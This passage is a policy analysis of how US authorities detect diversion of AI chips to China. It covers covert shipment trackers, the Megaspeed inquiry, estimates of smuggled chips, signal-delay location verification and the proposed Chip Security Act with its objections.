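US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the practice. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but in one 2024 shipment they also put some inside the servers. BIS typically takes part, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may too.

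A tracker can show where a shipment goes after delivery without anyone asking the buyer for access. If a tracker transmits from Shenzhen a week after the server reached Malaysia, investigators have a lead long before an officer would have visited. But a tracker in the packaging shows only where the box is, and the server may no longer be in it.

According to Reuters, the trackers were meant to help build cases against people and companies that break export rules. No tracker is known to have been credited with exposing the diversion in a public AI chip case. This may be due more to secrecy than to the trackers failing, since investigators have good reason not to describe a method they still use.

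Investigators put trackers in shipments that they already consider risky, so the trackers are more useful for testing existing suspicions than for finding unknown smugglers. Trackers may also deter some people. The ALX complaint quotes a message telling an associate to look carefully for a tracker, which suggests that smugglers knew about trackers and made some effort to find them. Putting trackers in randomly chosen shipments could help estimate the diversion rate, but the authorities are not known to do this.

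### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Its case shows that a site visit can establish little when nobody publishes a full count of the chips. In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining whether the company was routing chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges were public as of December 1, 2026.

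Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. That December, Bloomberg reported import records showing that Megaspeed had brought in more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware.

These findings are compatible. The records show that hardware arrived, not where it is now. Nvidia's visits can support the company's account only for the chips its staff looked at. Accounting for all the hardware would require comparing the serial numbers of everything Megaspeed imported with the machines at all its sites, and no such comparison is public. It is also unclear whether US officials visited and, if they did, what they found. Even a perfect count would not rule out remote use by Chinese customers.

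The history of the investigation is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Public Trust Tracker, relying on the newspaper's unnamed sources, says that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Kessler, the head of BIS. It adds that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has confirmed an investigation.

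Megaspeed says the reports lack verifiable evidence and has hired outside lawyers to investigate them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026) reports that Nvidia's independent directors have opened their own inquiry.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). Nvidia had reinstated him by November 25, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. The reported relationship strengthens the case for an independent count of the chips, because Nvidia's own visits are some of the main public evidence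 in Megaspeed's favor. Neither the resignation nor the reinstatement is evidence about where the chips are.

### Which methods exposed the cases

The table separates methods that may have started a case from those that only helped later.

| Source of discovery | May have come first | Helped later or gave supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's post-shipment report | None known | None known |
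| End-use check | ALX, though the order of events is unclear | Possibly Super Micro; result of the visit not public |
| Seller's audit or diligence | Super Micro; Thailand attempt, according to Nvidia | None known |
| Informant or witness | Singapore | Gatekeeper |
| Customs or financial data | None confirmed | Gatekeeper, ALX, Super Micro and Megaspeed |
| Covert tracker | None known | Possibly some cases that are not public |
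| Journalism | None confirmed | Megaspeed |

It is unclear how the Florida, Taiwan and California cases were discovered. Journalists drew public attention to Megaspeed, but Commerce was already looking into the company.

Company filings can also provide leads, although none is known to have resulted in a prosecution for diverting AI chips. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese parent of one Nvidia partner disclosed to Beijing that it had obtained Super Micro servers with banned Nvidia chips. Investigators can read such filings without access to a data center, but a company that expects scrutiny can omit the details.

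### Why prosecutions are a biased sample

Prosecuted cases are an unrepresentative sample of diversion. American prosecutors need defendants they can reach and evidence that those people knew what they were doing. They can more easily prosecute a scheme with a buyer in Houston or a manager in California, and with incriminating messages on a phone. If a factory in Taiwan sells servers to a shell company in Malaysia and the owners disappear, prosecutors may have nobody to arrest.

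Indictments also give an incomplete account of how a case began. Prosecutors include enough to support the charges and may leave out an informant or an intelligence report they want to protect. An end-use check could have started the Florida case without anyone outside the government knowing.

A successful check often doesn't lead to a court case. Suppose an officer visits a data center in Malaysia before it receives its second order of 500 servers and finds an empty building. BIS warns the seller, which cancels the order. The visit has prevented the diversion of 500 servers, so there is no diversion to prosecute and probably no press release. BIS can also refuse a license or put the buyer on the Unverified List without charging anyone. If the prospect of a visit made the buyer give up earlier, the prevented diversion would be even harder to count.

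The lack of cases that clearly began with a check is still some evidence, though weak, against the checks' effectiveness. BIS is asking Congress for 40 more officers abroad, so it would have good reason to publicize a visit that had uncovered a $500 million diversion. It might be keeping quiet to protect an investigation, but it would not have to do so indefinitely. Commerce officials also described a similar pattern to GAO in 2004.

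### How many chips are missing

CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were diverted in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The model behind the estimate used public evidence, so its quality depends on news reports and other partial signs of a hidden trade. Reporters may count the same order twice or miss the best-hidden sales, and dealers in Shenzhen may advertise chips they do not have.

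In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. At $50,000 per chip, the average price in the $120 million order that CNAS cited, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips. The $1 billion figure is a minimum based on what reporters could document, not an estimate of the whole trade.

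Nvidia has long disputed the scale of the problem. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, citing the size and weight of Nvidia's systems. The company has also argued that diverted products would get no service, support or updates. According to Gizmodo, it was still calling reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched" in December 2025.

Two guilty pleas weaken these objections. Hsu's came before the December comment and Sun's came after it. The objection about size applies better to a 72-chip rack than to the eight-chip servers in the Super Micro case. Nvidia's point about support is more persuasive, since smuggled chips are less useful without it, but buyers were evidently willing to pay anyway. Patel notes that Nvidia has also said it cannot see what happens after hardware leaves authorized channels. If so, its failure to find diversion is weak evidence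 that there is none.

The prosecutions provide a rough check on the estimates. The Super Micro, Gatekeeper and California cases together involve about $970 million of chips and servers, equivalent to about 19,400 chips at $50,000 each. The order that the officer in Singapore tried to trace comes to about 570 chips. The next table assumes that smuggling continued at a constant rate for two years.

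| Chips diverted per year | Total over two years | Share in the three large cases | Share in the order checked in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 97 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 140,000 | 280,000 | 7 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 3 percent | 0.1 percent |

These percentages are crude, because much of the $970 million is still only alleged, part of the Gatekeeper total never left the country, and the Singapore order dates from 2023. But the first row is hard to believe, since it would mean that prosecutors had found nearly all the diverted chips. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would alone amount to about 10,000 chips, allegedly diverted in about three weeks of 2025. Either smuggling in 2025 was well above CNAS's low estimate for 2024, or the allegations are badly exaggerated.

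The one visit known to have helped an AI chip prosecution involved less than 3 percent of the chips by any of the three estimates. End-use checks may have exposed or prevented much more diversion, but the public cannot tell without knowing how many AI servers BIS officers looked for and how many they could not find.

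## Whether chips can be located without a visit

A chip connected to the internet can show roughly where it is by answering a message fast enough, because a signal can travel only so far in a given time. Engineers have demonstrated this on an Nvidia chip, and Nvidia has software that covers about 100,000 chips. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of location check. But no public diversion case is known to have begun with a location check.

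### How signal delay limits distance

The measurement needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its unique cryptographic key, then returns the signature. The landmark stops the timer and uses a matching public key to confirm which chip signed. It then calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

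D = v × (T − s) / 2

The chip's maximum distance is v(T − s)/2, where T is the round-trip time, s is the time the chip takes to sign, and v is the signal's speed. The division by two is needed because the signal travels both ways. Light in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and signing takes almost no time, the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

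It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time that signing could take, since a cheater might sign faster than expected. (Radio links and hollow fiber carry signals at up to about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,500 km.)

Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a challenge from a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur over ordinary fiber. The chip's owner could put another computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenge, but that computer wouldn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

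A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection, and a smuggler can also add delay on purpose. Signal delay can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but it can prove that a chip is in China only if the chip replies quickly to a landmark close to China, which a smuggler would try to prevent.

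The next table uses approximate straight-line distances and the speed of light in ordinary fiber.

| Landmark | Round trip | Greatest distance | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 10 ms | 1,000 km | Mainland China | Singapore and much of Sumatra |
| Kuala Lumpur | 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore as well | The nearest part of Sumatra |
| Hanoi | 10 ms | 1,000 km | Shanghai and Beijing | Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
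| Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km | All of China | Other places around Hanoi |

Ruling out mainland China is fairly easy for a server in Malaysia. Telling Malaysia from Singapore can be much harder, because data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor are just across a narrow strait from Singapore. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

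Verifiers can narrow the area where a chip could be by using several landmarks, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach and notes that locating chips near the border of a restricted country may require unusually high accuracy. According to the paper, network-based methods provide useful additional evidence but are not sufficient on their own.

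### How CSET compared the methods

CSET's September 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of ways to locate chips. It judges each method on four criteria, which roughly mean that an outsider can check the result (verifiability), the result is precise enough to be useful (accuracy), a cheater would find it hard to fake (security), and the verifier can repeat the test (repeatability).

CSET considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and signal delay, one of three kinds of geolocation, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy, as Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

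Avellar and Grunewald, who disagree with CSET about mailing in chips, are kinder to video inspections too.

| Method | CSET's assessment | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria | Highly effective, invasive |
| Signal delay | Meets all four criteria | Highly effective, not invasive |
| Mailing in a chip | Not secure enough | Highly effective, relatively invasive |
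| Video inspection | Not secure enough | Moderately effective, relatively invasive |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| GPS | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| Identifying the networks a chip connects to | Not secure enough | Not rated |

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS works poorly inside data centers. Video can be faked, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an auditor could ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which would at least make it harder to use a recording.

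To compare costs, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Nobody has measured how often either method catches a real smuggler, so the result depends on how well the scenarios cover what smugglers would do.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on earlier IAPS work, put it at under $1 million for developing the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. If the network covers a million chips, the higher landmark figure comes to $12.50 per chip a year. These estimates leave out the cost of the officials who would have to investigate suspicious results.

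CSET prefers a central system based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up leads. One body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would know where each chip is supposed to be and be responsible for reporting when it is somewhere else. Centralizing this responsibility matters because a chip may change hands several times before anyone installs it.

CSET recommends using a third party certified by BIS for the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that they could test several before BIS decided whether to require a particular one.

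### The shortcomings CSET warns about

CSET warns that "significant shortcomings" limit the net value of location verification and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost to smugglers would deter. He said enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings, because stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

The method is only coarsely accurate. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it also cannot locate a chip that is still in its box. It works only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so the verifier cannot detect a diversion in transit. This gap is serious because a front company may never install the chips at the declared site.

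A deadline for the first response would help. If a server reaches Malaysia in July and none of its chips have responded by September, BIS has a reason to ask where the server is. The buyer might still be waiting for electricity or cooling equipment, but it would have to explain the delay and perhaps show the unopened boxes.

The route a reply takes can also distort the location estimate. A smuggler can send replies by a roundabout route to hide where a chip is. A fast private connection could make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit on signal speed. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements. They propose dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip belongs.

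Makers can add the feature to some existing chips through a software update, but the new owner of a smuggled chip has little reason to install it. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A requirement that applied only to later exports would not help locate them.

### What Nvidia and others have built

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* makes the case for using signal delay to locate AI chips, and suggests that regulators could use the results to look for missing chips and decide where to send investigators. A small team of software engineers later built a working demonstration on an Nvidia H100 in a few weeks, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a paper supporting the bill from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The demonstration is good evidence that a chip already on the market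 can answer a challenge, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

By December 2025, Nvidia was piloting its own version. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the software uses the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to work out which country or region the chip is in. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200 and B300, and was considering it for older generations.

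Nvidia initially made its Fleet Intelligence software optional. In late November 2026, it said it would require the software at cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The software already covered about 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to data centers.

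The software's coverage of 100,000 chips is evidence that it can run at scale. But Nvidia is not known to have reported catching a diversion with it, and the companies that installed it voluntarily were probably among the least likely to smuggle. Requiring the software would extend it to less willing customers. It might still miss the resellers and shell companies that appear in the criminal cases, because they might not count as cloud companies and Nvidia may not know that they have its chips.

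A proper field trial would have to include cheating, and no such trial is public. Data centers could agree to move some chips to another country, or to delay their replies, without telling the verifier which ones. The verifier would then have to pick out those chips from thousands that had stayed in place. The share it found and the number of chips it wrongly flagged would measure detection better than another successful demonstration would.

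Nvidia's system also lacks the independence that CSET recommends, because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that locate them. It could lose customers if it found diversion. On December 3, 2026, however, Huang reversed his earlier denial that diversion happens, telling a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

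### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would have required a "chip security mechanism" on products under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

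The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the act becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Secretary must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports, so it would reach servers that § 743.2 misses, such as those shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

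The committee's text does not necessarily require signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software, built-in features of the chip and physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce would choose among the options. Companies' own attestations are another possibility, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce accepted a buyer's signed statement, the act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

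Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because a predictable audit gives a smuggler time to prepare. The text neither requires random audits nor prevents Commerce from requiring them. Rehman would also like shorter deadlines, like those in the 2025 version.

The act was close to becoming law in December 2026. On December 8, lawmakers released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill includes the Chip Security Act, was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, and then needed votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds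 AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The negotiators may have changed the committee's terms, and the act's effect would depend largely on which methods Commerce chose.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia later decided to require its own software, which makes Foster's account more plausible. "Untested" is still fair if it means that nobody has publicly tested the method against smugglers.

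### Objections and replies

Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so a landmark could not reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that the owners could use on-site audits instead. This option protects legitimate users, but smugglers could also claim that chips that do not respond are offline for security. Commerce would have to inspect a good share of the offline sites, even though location verification is supposed to reduce the need for inspections.

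False alarms are harder to dismiss. A system that covered a million chips and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them each month would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, more than half the number of end-use checks that BIS completed in all of fiscal year 2025. The verifier can reduce false alarms by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay. The alarms may also be easier to resolve than their number suggests, because chips in one building share network connections and hundreds of alarms may have a single cause. AI Frontiers treats an unexpectedly slow reply as a warning sign in itself, which is reasonable if it leads to a question before any penalty.

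R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that mandatory tracking would give attackers a new way in, and that putting the act in the defense bill has limited debate about it. A flaw in software required on every exported chip could affect many customers at once. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not what it is computing. That addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about programming errors, which can occur even in software with a harmless purpose.

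The act's supporters also deny that location checks amount to a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. The checks don't require one, but IAPS wrote in 2024 that regulators might eventually be able to lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Congress could reduce worry about a kill switch by limiting what Commerce can require to a signed reply.

Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then use a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to sign for a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark would record a perfect result. This would be worse than a false alarm, because it would give BIS confidence in a wrong location. Extracting keys from thousands of chips might be slow and expensive, though one successful method could spread quickly among smugglers. Tee and Happel propose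 identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead, and they matched chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

Foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to an American company. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask about backdoors after US politicians began pushing for location checks. They also cite software experts who think Nvidia could add location verification without weakening its products' security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that companies already collect more revealing data, such as chips' temperature and power consumption. But a customer in India may object more to the US government requiring the data collection than to how much data Nvidia collects. Letting outside experts examine the software would probably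 reassure that customer more than promises from Nvidia or Congress.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale. Nvidia's 100,000 chips make that claim harder to maintain, although checking a chip's region from time to time is less demanding than tracking it continuously. The article also argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who uses it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies to a location check would look the same in either case.

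The second objection is right, and better landmarks won't address it. BIS now restricts some remote use through its November 2026 rule, but it needs information about customers to enforce the rule. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, though they rate such audits as only moderately effective and relatively invasive.

### How this compares with a report or a visit

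| | Post-shipment report | Government visit | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the chip | Never | On the day | Whenever the chip answers |
| Needs the owner's cooperation | No | Yes, to enter the building | Yes, to keep the chip connected |
| Front company that never installs the chips | Records the false buyer | Can find an empty building | Can reveal that no chip ever answered |
| Later move to another country | Not updated | Seen only if the visit comes afterwards | Can raise an alarm at the next check |
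| Sale to a buyer in the same city | Not updated | Can reveal it | Usually misses it |
| Remote use from China | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |

Measuring signal delay is most useful for detecting diversion after a delivery that appeared legitimate. If the Malaysian firm sells its server to a broker in the seventh month, the chips will stop responding or respond too slowly, and BIS could find out within days.

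The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case show how the methods could work together. A replica has no working chip, so it could not have signed a challenge. The smugglers could still have kept the real servers offline and claimed that the ones in the warehouse were waiting to be installed. But an officer who knew that none of the chips had ever responded to a challenge could have asked the staff to plug in a server.
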